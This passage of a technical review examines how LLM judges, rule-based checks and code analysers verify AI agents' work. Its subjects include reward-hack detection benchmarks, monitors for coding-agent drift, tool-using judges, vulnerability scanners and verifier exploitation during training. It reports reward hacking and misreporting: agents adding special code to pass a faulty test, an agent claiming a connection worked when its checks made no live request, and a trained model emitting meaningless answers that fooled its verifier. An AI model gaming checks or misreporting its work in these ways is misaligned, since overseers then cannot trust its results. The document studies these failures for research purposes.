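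More evidence might have helped the LLM judge as well. Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem whose test wrongly expected 0 to count as a positive whole number. An agent had added special code to pass that test. The judge had not seen the test, so the code could look like an ordinary mistake. The failed test and its expected answer would have shown why the code was there.

### Comparing one run with others

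A judge may also recognise a gamed run more easily when it sees honest ones alongside it. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, using 517 transcripts, 249 of them honest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, which cover 54 ways of gaming a task, and three engineers checked them. Judges saw the transcripts one at a time or in groups of five or ten.

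GPT-5.2, the best judge, scored 45% on single transcripts and 63% in the contrastive setting. The score is the average of two F1 values, one for gamed runs and one for honest ones. Tossing a coin would score about 50% on this evenly split set, so 63% is weak. Every flag Claude Opus 4.5 raised on single transcripts was correct, but it flagged very few. Its score was 34 points higher when it judged transcripts in groups of ten.

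Most of the improvement in naming the type of gaming came from showing judges five transcripts instead of one. Judges also did better when more of the group was honest, probably because they had a clearer picture of normal work. Judging transcripts in groups suits training, where a model often makes many attempts at the same task. It is harder to apply to a single deployed agent, and it makes the verdict on one transcript depend on which others the judge sees.

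Even with the comparison, judges found subtler tricks harder to identify than visible ones. They could usually name the type of gaming when an agent had altered tests or targeted particular test cases. They did much worse with misuse of tools or leaked information, where they had to understand what the task allowed. They also trusted the people in the transcript too much. If the user missed the trick and accepted the work, judges often concluded that the work was fine.

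### Rules that detect drift

Deterministic rules can also decide when to call an LLM. In Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, the subject is a system called LivePlan, which watches coding agents while they fix bugs. Its program records each step as part of a graph of actions and as a phase of the work: finding the bug, reproducing it, patching or validating. It then looks for ten kinds of drift, including these:

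| Sign in the record | Drift | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A patch comes before any search for the bug | Skipped phase | Block the action and give advice |
| The agent submits without testing its patch | Skipped phase | Block the action and give advice |
| The same actions repeat in a loop | Oscillation | Block the action and give advice |
| More than seven steps in a row belong to one phase | Stagnation | Let the action proceed and give advice |

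The system uses an LLM to write the advice for the next step, but not to determine whether the agent has drifted. If the LLM has written advice within the last five steps, the system uses a standard message instead.

Liu and colleagues compared this with an LLM that reviewed the run every five steps and with rules that triggered only standard messages. The table shows the share of bugs fixed in a set of difficult Python tasks.

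| Agent's model | No monitor | Rules, standard messages | LLM every five steps | Rules, then LLM advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

The LLM that reviewed every five steps sometimes misread the situation. In one run, it advised the agent to keep searching when the agent had just opened the code that contained the bug. With periodic reviews, the three agents failed to fix a total of 44 bugs that they had fixed without a monitor, compared with 11 under LivePlan. The rules cost almost nothing to run, and the LLM's advice cost $0.01–0.06 per task.

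Some of LivePlan's lead over periodic reviews was luck, because agents behave differently from run to run. The lead shrank to between 0.5 and 3.2 percentage points when the researchers kept only tasks that had the same outcome in two unmonitored runs.

These results measure how many bugs the agents fixed, not how accurately the rules identified runs in trouble. LivePlan's LLM stepped in at least once in 83–94% of runs on these tasks, so an intervention is a poor predictor of whether a run will fail. A long search through the files may waste time, or a difficult bug may require it. The design works because a mistaken alarm usually adds only a few words of unnecessary advice. A monitor that reported every such alarm to a person would be much less useful.

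### What a diff settles

A diff shows exactly what changed, and for many code reviews that is the most useful evidence a model can get. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) gave eight models 350 proposed code changes and measured what share of the human reviewers' complaints each model also raised. With the diff and a short summary, the models raised 15–31% of the complaints. All eight did worse when the prompt also described the surrounding code, and worse again when it included information about the tests.

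Kumar attributes this to diluted attention. But the longest prompt had a budget of only 2,500 tokens, compared with 2,000 for the shortest, so the quality of the added material may matter more than its length. *AACR-Bench* (2026) similarly found that when a search had retrieved irrelevant code, models reliably caught only problems visible in the diff, such as spelling errors and style violations. The test set also favours diffs, because in about two thirds of the changes the reviewers' complaints concerned the changed lines. For the Android driver, a diff would leave out the decisive declaration of `count`.

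An event record shows what an agent did, much as a diff shows what changed in code. Sun and colleagues added a review procedure based on their graph to a coding agent in five trials. In one, the agent had run four checks on a connection to an outside service, and all four had passed. Without the review, the agent reported that the connection worked. With the review, it found in the record that the checks had reused a stored response and made no live request, and it corrected the claim. They ran each case only once with the review and once without, and the procedure also told the agent what to look for, so the graph may not account for all of the improvement.

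Such records can settle what happened, but a monitor usually has to answer a further question:

| What the record establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted the test script after the tests had passed | Was it tidying up, or hiding something? |
| The evaluation now uses similarity instead of exact match | Did the user agree to this? |
| The check made no live request | Did the task require one? |
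| The agent spent nine steps reading files | Did the bug call for that much reading? |

The transcript sometimes includes the agent's reason for an action. In one of the deletions in EvilGenie, Gemini had announced before starting that it would remove the test file at the end. That makes it more plausible that Gemini was tidying up, but the announcement is still the agent's own account, and a program can confirm only that the agent wrote it.

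Whether an agent's action was permitted depends on the user's messages. The user may have allowed a change in advance, approved it later or ruled it out 40,000 tokens earlier. Approval of a result is weaker than approval of the method, because the user may not know what the agent changed. A monitor that receives a diff or an event record therefore also needs the user's instructions in their original wording and what the agent told the user before each approval.

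## Should the judge choose and run the checks itself?

Letting the judge choose its own checks works well when the verdict depends on something it can't see or can't work out by reading, such as a library's documentation or an exact count. It works badly when the model can't use its tools properly or treats them as unnecessary. No study seems to have tested whether the same deterministic checks help more when the judge chooses to run them than when their results are already in its prompt. The closest comparison, in fact-checking, found that letting a model direct the search took several times as many model calls and brought no clear gain.

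### One judgment from start to finish

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a judge that compares two answers to the same question. One of their questions asks about the architectural inspiration for the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Both answers are fluent, but one gives the tower nine storeys and the other eight. The judge would handle this pair in four steps:

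1. **Initial assessment.** An LLM reads each answer and fills in a form. The form asks, for example, whether the text contains facts that a web search could check and whether running code might help.
2. **Choice of tool.** A fixed rule converts the form into a choice among a fact-checker, a code runner and a maths checker. Here it would choose the fact-checker. If no tool seems useful, the system falls back on an ordinary judge that only reads.
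3. **Result.** The fact-checker splits each answer into single facts, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, searches the web and marks the fact as true or false. "The tower has nine storeys" should fail.
4. **Verdict.** An LLM reads the question, both answers and the marked facts, and picks the better answer.

Ordinary programs do only part of the checking. An LLM decides what counts as a fact and whether the search results support it. For code, an LLM writes the tests and a program runs them. The final judge therefore reads findings that contain another model's judgments.

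Other designs give the judge more freedom. You et al. describe judges that search only when their evidence seems insufficient and judges that run new experiments on what they are judging. The agent in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) has up to eight rounds to gather evidence. It is prompted to start with a web search, add a scholarly search for claims about research, and prefer running code for claims that involve calculation.

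### Where tools improved agreement with the truth

Findeis and colleagues measured how often the judge picked the answer known to be better, so random guessing would score 50%. The table compares GPT-4o using ArenaHard, a strong existing prompt, with the tool-using system that falls back on that same judge.

| Answers compared | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, one with planted errors | 78% | 80% |
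| Solutions to competition programming problems | 38% | 72% |
| Solutions to problems from RewardMATH, a maths test | 88% | 93% |

The gain on factual answers depends heavily on the starting point. With a prompt that merely asked for the better text, GPT-4o scored 63% without tools and 81% with them. ArenaHard, which has the judge write its own answer first, achieved most of that gain without any search. (Three human annotators averaged 77% when they chose a winner.)

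The gain on programming is large partly because the judges without tools did worse than chance. The wrong solutions came from GPT-4 and the right ones from an existing collection, and the judges tended to prefer GPT-4's code. Running the code corrected this preference, which a better reading prompt had not done.

Tools did not always help. On 116 school maths problems that GPT-4o itself had failed to solve, the ArenaHard judge did better without tools, and the tool-using versions agreed with the ground truth only about 56% of the time. On simple coding tasks, where good judges already scored above 97%, tools lowered agreement by up to nine percentage points. The researchers suspect that running the code added noise.

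On general chat and safety questions, the system fell back on the ordinary judge in 74% of cases and lost at most about two points. The researchers examined 30 of its errors on these questions and found that it had picked an unsuitable tool in nine. In some of these, the system should have chosen the answer that refused a dangerous request, but it fact-checked both answers and preferred the more accurate one.

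The fixed steps also mattered. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search without these steps, it did no better than with no tools and often failed to return a readable verdict. Newer models have had much more training in tool use, so this result may not hold for them.

The study doesn't report a price per verdict, but the tool-using steps used most of the computing power in its experiments. The fact-checker makes up to three searches per fact by default. Two answers with ten facts each could require 60 searches, plus the model calls to split, rewrite and assess the facts.

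### Looking up a doubtful claim

A judge can avoid much of this effort by searching only for the claims it is unsure about. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with VERA, which judges the reasoning behind an answer to a coding task. VERA's judge, GPT-4o mini, can choose to search the web to verify a technical claim. It scores the reasoning from 1 to 10, and a second call lowers the score if the task was ambiguous and the reasoning didn't account for that.

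In one case, a model had to write a function that resets Python's logging system while a program is running. Its second step was to call `logging.shutdown()`. According to Python's documentation, that function should be called only when a program exits, and nothing should use the logging system afterward. Two LLM-based evaluators that could not search gave the reasoning 3 out of 3 and 4 out of 5. VERA looked up the function and gave the reasoning 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

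The researchers also ran VERA without the external verification. The table shows how often sound reasoning scored higher than flawed reasoning when one example of each was drawn at random, so 0.5 is chance.

| Coding task | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| Writing functions | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Fixing bugs in real projects | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Summarising code | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Detecting bugs | 0.72 | 0.67 |

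Search helped on all four tasks, and considerably more than the correction for ambiguity did. The largest difference is the least certain, because only 21 of the 111 bug-fixing examples had sound reasoning. The first two sets come from public software projects, so a search might sometimes have found the real solution rather than the documentation. Even with search, VERA ranked roughly three in ten pairs in the wrong order.

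### Training a judge to use its tool

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge to write and run Python code. Their system, TIR-Judge, reasons in words, writes a short program, reads its output, and repeats this until it reaches a verdict. During training, each attempt earned:

reward = C × (0.1 + 0.9 × T)

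C is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. T is 1 only if the output has the right format, the code runs without errors and the judge makes at most three calls. A correct verdict with broken code earns a tenth of the full reward. On safety and general helpfulness questions, T is 1 only if the judge doesn't use the tool, so the researchers partly decided in advance when a check was worth running.

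The table shows how often three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model chose the better of two answers:

| Judge | Reasoning and other checkable tasks | Following instructions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no tool | 65.5% | 61.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with the tool, untrained | 65.7% | 52.5% | 54.9% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 75.7% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

Just giving Qwen the tool made it worse on two of the three tests. With a code tool, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, scored three points higher on the first test and slightly lower on the other two.

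Training alone could have improved the judge, so the researchers also used the same data to train a version that could not run code. The version that could run code did better on reasoning and following instructions, but slightly worse on chat and safety.

One example shows how running code helps a judge. The task was to write a letter entirely in capitals, with at least 40 Os. Qwen3-8B tried to count by reading, found 23 Os in one letter and 20 in the other, and preferred the second letter because it supposedly had more. TIR-Judge counted with code and found 58 and 60, so both letters had enough. It also found that the second letter was not all in capitals, and chose the first.

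A judge that uses tools can still be fast. TIR-Judge was faster than the text-only judges in the researchers' efficiency test, partly because its training favoured short solutions with few tool calls.

### Supplied or fetched?

None of these experiments shows whether a judge should fetch its own evidence, because the judges without tools never received the tools' results. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which models judged 516 records of agents' work, has the same problem. Tools raised DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 from 64% to 77% and GPT-5 mini's from 59% to 72%, but only the judges with tools could inspect the files, databases and documents that the agents left. A program might have collected the same information and put it in the prompt.

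In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) come closer to a fair test. They checked 293 claims with one small open model, which judged each claim from at most eight passages. In the simplest version, a program searched once, using the claim as the query. In another, an agent chose the searches, read passages, decided when to stop and nominated passages for the judge. Both versions searched the same collection and used the same judge and passage limit.

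The agent brought no consistent gain. With a small collection, it had little left to find because the single search had already returned complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The agent and the other adaptive methods used two to nine times as many model calls. With full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages, the accuracy of the single search fell by 17 to 29 points. This gave the agent much more room to help, and it changed what the judge read, but it didn't recover the lost accuracy. The agent also showed no clear gain on 714 further claims.

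This is partly because more searching can't correct a misjudgment. With the small collections, the single-search system wrongly reported a lack of evidence for 34 claims, and for 33 of them the complete evidence was in the prompt. In 15 of those 33 cases the judge declined to decide, and in the other 18 the system's validation rules overturned a definite verdict.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) ran a smaller test in which the judge could request a second search, which it did for 25–31% of claims. Compared with a single search, this gave six more correct verdicts on 63 claims from one dataset and two fewer on 55 claims from another. The second search also returned eight passages instead of three, so the gain may have come from the extra text. When the judge was given the right evidence, accuracy was 87% on the first dataset and 71% on the second, compared with 48%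 and 56% with the optional second search.

Letting the judge fetch evidence should help most when one result determines what to look for next. Pavlíček and colleagues use the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. To check it, a judge may have to find the founder's name, then her birthplace, then the country it is in, and a program can't write the second query before it has the first answer. Checking code often requires the same kind of step-by-step search, which may be why Xiong and Zhang's agent recognised many more false alarms once it could move between files.

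But these comparisons all use raw material, such as passages or files, not computed findings. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compares judges that investigate with one that works from a snapshot, using the same transcripts and underlying model. However, these are complete systems that also differ in other ways. To isolate the effect of how a judge obtains evidence, researchers would have to run a fixed set of checks on every item and give the same judge either all the results or the option to request each one.

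### The checks a judge doesn't run

The case for letting the judge choose is that most checks are irrelevant to most items. A judge that requests only what it needs avoids reading dozens of notes about operations that were never in doubt. It can also save resource-intensive tests for difficult cases. But limiting its effort can make it less accurate. In AJ-Bench, DeepSeek-V3.2 became more accurate as Shi and colleagues allowed it more rounds of interaction, with the largest gains when the limit was low. More reasoning didn't reliably improve the judges.

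The judge also has to recognise that it needs a check, and the items that fool a reader are the ones least likely to prompt a check. The fix to the Android driver looks right, so a judge may see no reason to open the file that declares `count`. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Of 100 flawed changes, suppose a judge spots 50 by reading, and a check would expose 40 of the other 50:

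| When the check runs | Flawed changes caught |
|---|---|
| Always | 90 |
| On 70 of the changes, chosen at random | 78 |
| On the 50 that already look wrong and 20 of the others | 66 |

The last two judges run the check equally often, so a count of tool calls would not distinguish them, but the third judge's checks mostly confirm what it had already judged likely. The table assumes that the judge accepts the check's result.

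Choosing what to inspect is part of the judgment, and a judge that investigates can still get it wrong. OpenComputer's judge picked which screenshots to examine and still missed details that were clear in the saved file. When space for evidence is limited, another search can also do harm, because a new passage may push out one that the verdict depended on.

Coverage can also vary between runs, because a judge may open the decisive file in one run and not in another. Pavlíček and colleagues found that identical requests sometimes received different verdicts, and letting the judge choose its own evidence adds another source of variation. Stronger models may be better at suspecting what they can't see, but access alone is not enough, since Codex could search the entire kernel source and still dismissed many real bugs.

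## Which design copes better with cases it was not built for?

A judge that reads the raw material copes better with unfamiliar cases than a fixed set of checks, but its error rate on those cases is unknown until someone measures it. A check covers certain languages, file formats and types of defect. Outside that range it usually reports nothing, which looks the same as a clean result. LLMs can extend the range by writing new checks, but their untested changes often make a check worse.

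### An empty report has several meanings

If an analyser reports no problem in the Android driver, it may have examined the code and found nothing wrong. There are also less reassuring explanations:

- It has no rule for this type of defect.
- It never analysed the code, because its parser failed or time ran out.
- It lost track of a value, for instance inside a library function it has no description of.

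The rules tend to miss the same kinds of problem. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 security analysers and found that they repeatedly target well-known coding flaws such as buffer overflows, but give little coverage to insecure design, misconfiguration and supply-chain risks.

An analysis can fail without anyone noticing. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran three analysers on 20,000 vulnerable and fixed versions of C and C++ code. Every run of Semgrep, which matches code against patterns, reported success, but 79% of the cases had parser errors or timeouts in their logs. It is just as hard to notice when an analyser loses track of a flaw. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, conclude that a CodeQL alert disappearing after an ordinary-looking change is weak evidence that the flaw has been fixed.

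Analysers also miss most flaws of the types they do cover. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several tools on 265 known vulnerabilities, using each only for the types it supports. It also tested two general coding agents, which could search the project but received no findings from analysers.

| Tool | C/C++ flaws found (of 110) | Java flaws found (of 155) |
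|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 15 | 22 |
| Semgrep | 0 | 7 (of 105) |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 | – |
| SpotBugs | – | 23 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 66 | 99 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65 | 127 |

This comparison may be unfair to the analysers. Projects that already run them fix what they flag, and those flaws never reach a list of known vulnerabilities. The agents' models may also have been trained on text about some of the listed vulnerabilities.

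Even so, an empty report from an analyser with this record is only weak evidence that a change is safe. CodeQL found 14% of the 265 flaws. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes are vulnerable, and that CodeQL flags seven of them and no safe changes. Of the 993 changes it doesn't flag, 43 are still vulnerable, so an empty report lowers the risk only from 5% to 4.3%.

Tang and colleagues found that the number of findings was even less informative. They measured how often a random vulnerable version had more findings than a random fixed one, with ties counting as half. Every set-up they tested scored between 0.495 and 0.526, where 0.5 is chance. One reason is that many findings concerned something else in the same files. Of 39 CodeQL findings behind the largest drops in CodeQL's score, only six touched a line that the fix had changed.

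An LLM judge can make this worse by treating a list of findings as complete. In a pilot study by Liu and Gao, deepseek-chat judged 10 of 30 pairs of functions correctly alone and 11 with an analyser's notes. When the prompt presented the notes as a checklist, it judged five or six correctly, because it declared more functions safe after working through the list. The judges in the RFC study made a similar mistake when they accepted an incomplete record as proof that a document was still in force.

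Checks can also reject good work because it is unfamiliar, as when an answer matcher rejects a correct answer in a new form. In the project-scale study, CodeQL raised 6,345 null-pointer alarms on the multimedia software gpac. About three quarters of them concerned functions that never return null under gpac's own conventions.

### A judge with no fixed range

A judge that reads code isn't limited to a fixed list of defects, so it will give a verdict on a discount applied twice, or on code in a language that no analyser supports. But the verdict looks the same whether or not the judge is good at the task.

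Its error rate can also change greatly from one model or language to another. Li, Jiang and colleagues ran the two agents on recent versions of 24 projects and modules, where nobody had a list of the flaws in advance:

| Agent | False warnings, C/C++ | False warnings, Java |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Claude Code | 40 of 54 | 63 of 77 |

A builder who had measured Codex on C code and then switched to Claude Code would have badly underestimated the false alarms. The false-alarm figures depend on labels that Codex assigned, including to its own warnings, although people checked 621 labels from across the study and agreed with 94%. Nobody knows how many flaws either agent missed in these projects. On the known vulnerabilities, the agents tended to miss flaws in longer files, so they may do worse on a project with very long files than a benchmark suggests.

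Good results on old cases may not carry over to new ones. Before LLMs, researchers trained classifiers to predict which of an analyser's warnings developers would act on, using features such as a file's age and its ratio of comments to code. Some scored up to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kang, Aw and Lo (2022), in *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, found two faults in those tests:

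- **Leaked answers.** Some features measured the balance of real and false warnings in the same method or file, using the very labels that the classifier had to predict. If a method has only one warning, such a feature gives away the answer.
- **Repeated cases.** Most test warnings also appeared in the training data. Removing the duplicates cut the test set from 15,695 warnings to 2,615.

With both faults corrected, the classifiers did not do substantially better than a program that predicts developers will act on every warning.

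### How IRIS fills gaps in the rules

If an analyser misses a flaw because it lacks a description of some function, an LLM may be able to supply that description. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, give an example from cron-utils, a Java library for handling schedules. The function `isValid` accepts text from outside. If the text is invalid, the library puts it into an error message and passes the message to `buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate`, which executes any expressions in the message. An attacker could use this to run commands on the server.

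CodeQL can follow a path like this one, but only if it knows where the path starts and ends. Its hand-written descriptions cover more than 360 library modules and still lacked what it needed here. IRIS works in four steps:

1. CodeQL lists the library functions that the project calls and the project's own public functions.
2. An LLM labels the sources of untrusted data and the sinks for one type of vulnerability.
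3. CodeQL searches the project for paths from a source to a sink.
4. The LLM reads the code along each path and discards false alarms.

In cron-utils, the search produced eight paths. The LLM discarded five, and the real vulnerability was among the remaining three.

On 120 Java projects with one known vulnerability each, CodeQL alone found 27 and IRIS with GPT-4 found 55. IRIS needed GPT-4's labels for both sources and sinks to reach that total. It found 36 with GPT-4's sources and CodeQL's sinks, and 24 with CodeQL's sources and GPT-4's sinks. On average, 85% of the paths that IRIS reported in a project did not pass through the known flaw, compared with 90% for CodeQL. These figures may overstate the false alarms, because some of the paths may be real flaws that nobody had recorded. When the researchers inspected 50 alarms from IRIS, 27 showed a possible opening for an attack.

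Model strength mattered more for some steps than for others. A model with only 7 billion parameters found 52 vulnerabilities, nearly as many as GPT-4. But the final filtering step improved precision only for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, and made the smaller models' results worse.

Those models are now old, and upgrading IRIS has not helped it find more. The project-scale study reran it on 105 Java vulnerabilities of the same four types:

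| System | Vulnerabilities found | Share of warnings that matched a known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 17 | 8% |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 43 | 5% |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 33 | 7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 60 | 51% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 30% |

The researchers conclude that rigid workflows like that of IRIS can limit what a stronger model contributes.

### When the model writes the whole check

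Newer systems have the model write the rules. *QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a coding agent a description of a known vulnerability and the code before and after the fix. The agent then writes a CodeQL query. The query succeeds if it reports a path through the repaired section in the old version but not in the new one. With Claude Sonnet 4, QLCoder succeeded for 94 of 176 vulnerabilities. Of 130 that all three systems attempted, QLCoder's queries detected 80%, IRIS 35% and CodeQL's own queries 20%.

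This comparison favours QLCoder, which had seen the fix for each flaw, while the other two had to find the flaws themselves. Its queries are most useful for finding the same mistake elsewhere, and one of them led to two previously unknown bugs in other projects. But checks based on past fixes can be too narrow. KNighter, a system that writes checkers for C and C++ from past fixes, found none of the 110 flaws in the project-scale study.

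An LLM can also repair existing rules. CodeQL's query for double frees, in which a program releases the same memory twice, connects two releases only if they are in the same branch, so it misses cases where two separate `if` statements both run. *ARQ* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2026) finds and fixes such gaps by running code. An LLM writes two nearly identical programs, one that the query judges correctly and one that it is expected to misjudge. The system runs both with a sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors during execution. If the run confirms the gap, the LLM edits the query, and the system tests the new version on all the earlier programs before accepting it.

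The researchers also had the models edit the queries without running the test programs. The table shows how many real flaws 12 queries detected in FormAI, a large collection of C programs. The original queries detected 7,009.

| Model | Edited with test runs | Edited without test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15,406 | 7,483 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12,805 | 3,146 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12,457 | 849 |

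Across two collections of programs, the untested queries did worse than the originals in five of six comparisons. The models sometimes narrowed a query to prevent false alarms it wasn't raising, which only removed correct detections. This damage would be hard to notice in use, because at least 98.6% of the alarms from the untested queries were real, a rate as good as the originals'. The tested queries found far more flaws but also raised two to three times as many false alarms as the original 96.

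The main new risk of a model-written check is that a bad rule repeats its mistake in every project that uses it, whereas a judge that misreads one function makes only one mistake. The bad rule's results also look like any other analyser's output. Running test programs guards against bad rules only when the flaw they look for causes a detectable error during execution, which weak password hashing, for example, does not.

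### Do stronger models still gain from evidence?

In AI research, general methods that use more data and computing power have often outperformed hand-built features, a pattern called the bitter lesson. By this reasoning, a strong enough judge will work out for itself whatever an analyser could report, so preparing evidence is wasted effort. Codex, a general agent, supports this argument because it found almost twice as many vulnerabilities as IRIS, a purpose-built pipeline using the same model. But Codex could search files and run commands, so its success is evidence against fixed steps more than against computed facts.

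Li, Jiang and colleagues also gave several systems the same extra information, a correct list of the functions that allocate and release memory in each project. They measured how many of 50 memory leaks each system then found:

| System | Without the list | With the list | Share of missed leaks recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 3 | 28 | 53% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 34 | 45 | 69% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 48 | 80% |

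The gain from the list is the share of leaks an agent misses without it, multiplied by the share of those it finds with it. That is 0.32 × 0.69, or 22 percentage points, for Codex and 0.20 × 0.80, or 16 points, for Claude Code. Claude Code gained less only because it had missed fewer leaks to begin with. Two agents can't establish a trend, and a real list would contain errors. The figures also don't show whether the list caused false alarms.

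Weak models may gain less because they can't use the help. Wang, Li and colleagues tested QLCoder's documentation, syntax checks and feedback with several agents on 20 vulnerabilities. The share of successful queries rose from 10% to 35% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0% to 20% for GPT-5 with medium reasoning, but only from 0% to 5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 0%. *With a Little Help from My LLM Friends* (2025) found that some models made Semgrep's results less accurate when triaging its findings, but each new model did better. However, the behaviour graph for monitors helped all eight models on most measures.

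None of these studies tests successive generations of one model with and without the same evidence, so it is unclear how fast the gains shrink. But some gains should remain, because no model, however strong, can infer some inputs from the text, such as the build settings of a Linux kernel or the true owner of a leaked address. A judge with tools might be able to look these facts up, but it would then also be using evidence from outside the text.

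## Which design is easier to manipulate?

Persuasive text can sway an LLM judge, and a deterministic check has gaps that let some bad work through every time. How easily a design can be manipulated depends largely on how it combines the two. Bad work has to get past both if both must accept it, but a weakness in either is enough if only one must.

Judges face pressure from submitters and from models in training. A submitter wants a favourable verdict on one piece of work and may know how the judge operates. A model in training has no such aim, but over thousands of attempts it can find and learn from verifier errors that nobody knew about.

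### Matching answers in mathematics

The effect of training is easiest to see in mathematics, where problems usually have known answers. A rule-based verifier extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the known one, either as text or after converting both into mathematical expressions. It can accept "1/2" for "0.5" if it has a rule for that, but it may reject "180 minutes" when the known answer is "3 hours".

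In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a set of 8,000 model answers to problems from four training collections. GPT-4o labelled each answer as right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. They then tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on part of the set. More than 99% of the answers that the verifiers accepted were right, but on average the verifiers accepted only 86% of the right answers. That share fell to 78% on the hardest collection and below 60% on general science questions.

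This problem grows as models improve. One verifier recognised 92% of the correct answers from two strong reasoning models, clearly less than for weaker models. Strong models solve harder problems, whose answers are often long expressions with many equivalent forms.

An LLM can recognise many of these forms, so Huang and colleagues built a hybrid. The rules judge every answer first, and a small LLM gives a second opinion on those that the rules reject. They used this hybrid to train a 7-billion-parameter model and measured its average score on six maths tests. They also fine-tuned the small LLM to make it a better verifier, and repeated the training. The precision and recall below are for the second opinions only:

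| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Best average score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | – | 55.0 |
| Rules, then a small LLM | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Rules, then the same LLM fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

The first hybrid raised the score by 2.3 points and lengthened training by about a quarter. Training longer with the rules alone did not match this score. The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on the fixed test set but barely improved the score. After about 450 training steps, the reward from this verifier rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model had learned to give answers with no mathematical content, which the verifier accepted, and the model's performance then collapsed.

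The rules would have rejected these meaningless answers, but in this hybrid a rejection only sends the answer on to the LLM. Requiring both the rules and the LLM to accept an answer would have blocked them, but it would also have kept every mistaken rejection by the rules, which the hybrid was meant to correct.

The untuned LLM was not exploited during training, but when Huang and colleagues tested it with 13 types of deliberately bad answer, it accepted more than a fifth of the answers of several types. They suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover this vulnerability. Larger verifiers were usually harder to fool, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in maths accepted 12.0% of the bad answers on average, compared with 1.2% for a general model of the same size.

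xVerify, an LLM verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, did much better. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most about 1% of the bad answers in the six main categories. In training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict. However, they compared few verifiers of this kind, and those had also been trained differently.

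### What J measures

A single number, J, combines a verifier's two error rates:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

Suppose an answer receives a reward of 1 in training if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. The average reward for right answers is then 1 minus the share of them rejected, and the average for wrong answers is the share of them accepted. J is the first average minus the second. It matters for training because common methods compare several answers to the same question, so a bonus that every answer receives cancels out and the model learns only from the difference.

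Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for how the share of wrong answers, p, changes during training:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η sets the size of each training step, and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the model improves if J is above 0, stays the same if J is 0 and gets worse if J is below 0. With a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect verifier but ends in the same place. This assumes that errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is right.

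Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, report real error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. The table adds two invented verifiers:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (invented) | 5% | 30% | 0.65 |
| Lenient (invented) | 15% | 5% | 0.80 |
| Rule-based, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
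| LLM, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

Some models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi cover, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4. Wrong acceptances seem to do more damage than wrong rejections. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiments with J fixed at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

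### Error rates that change during training

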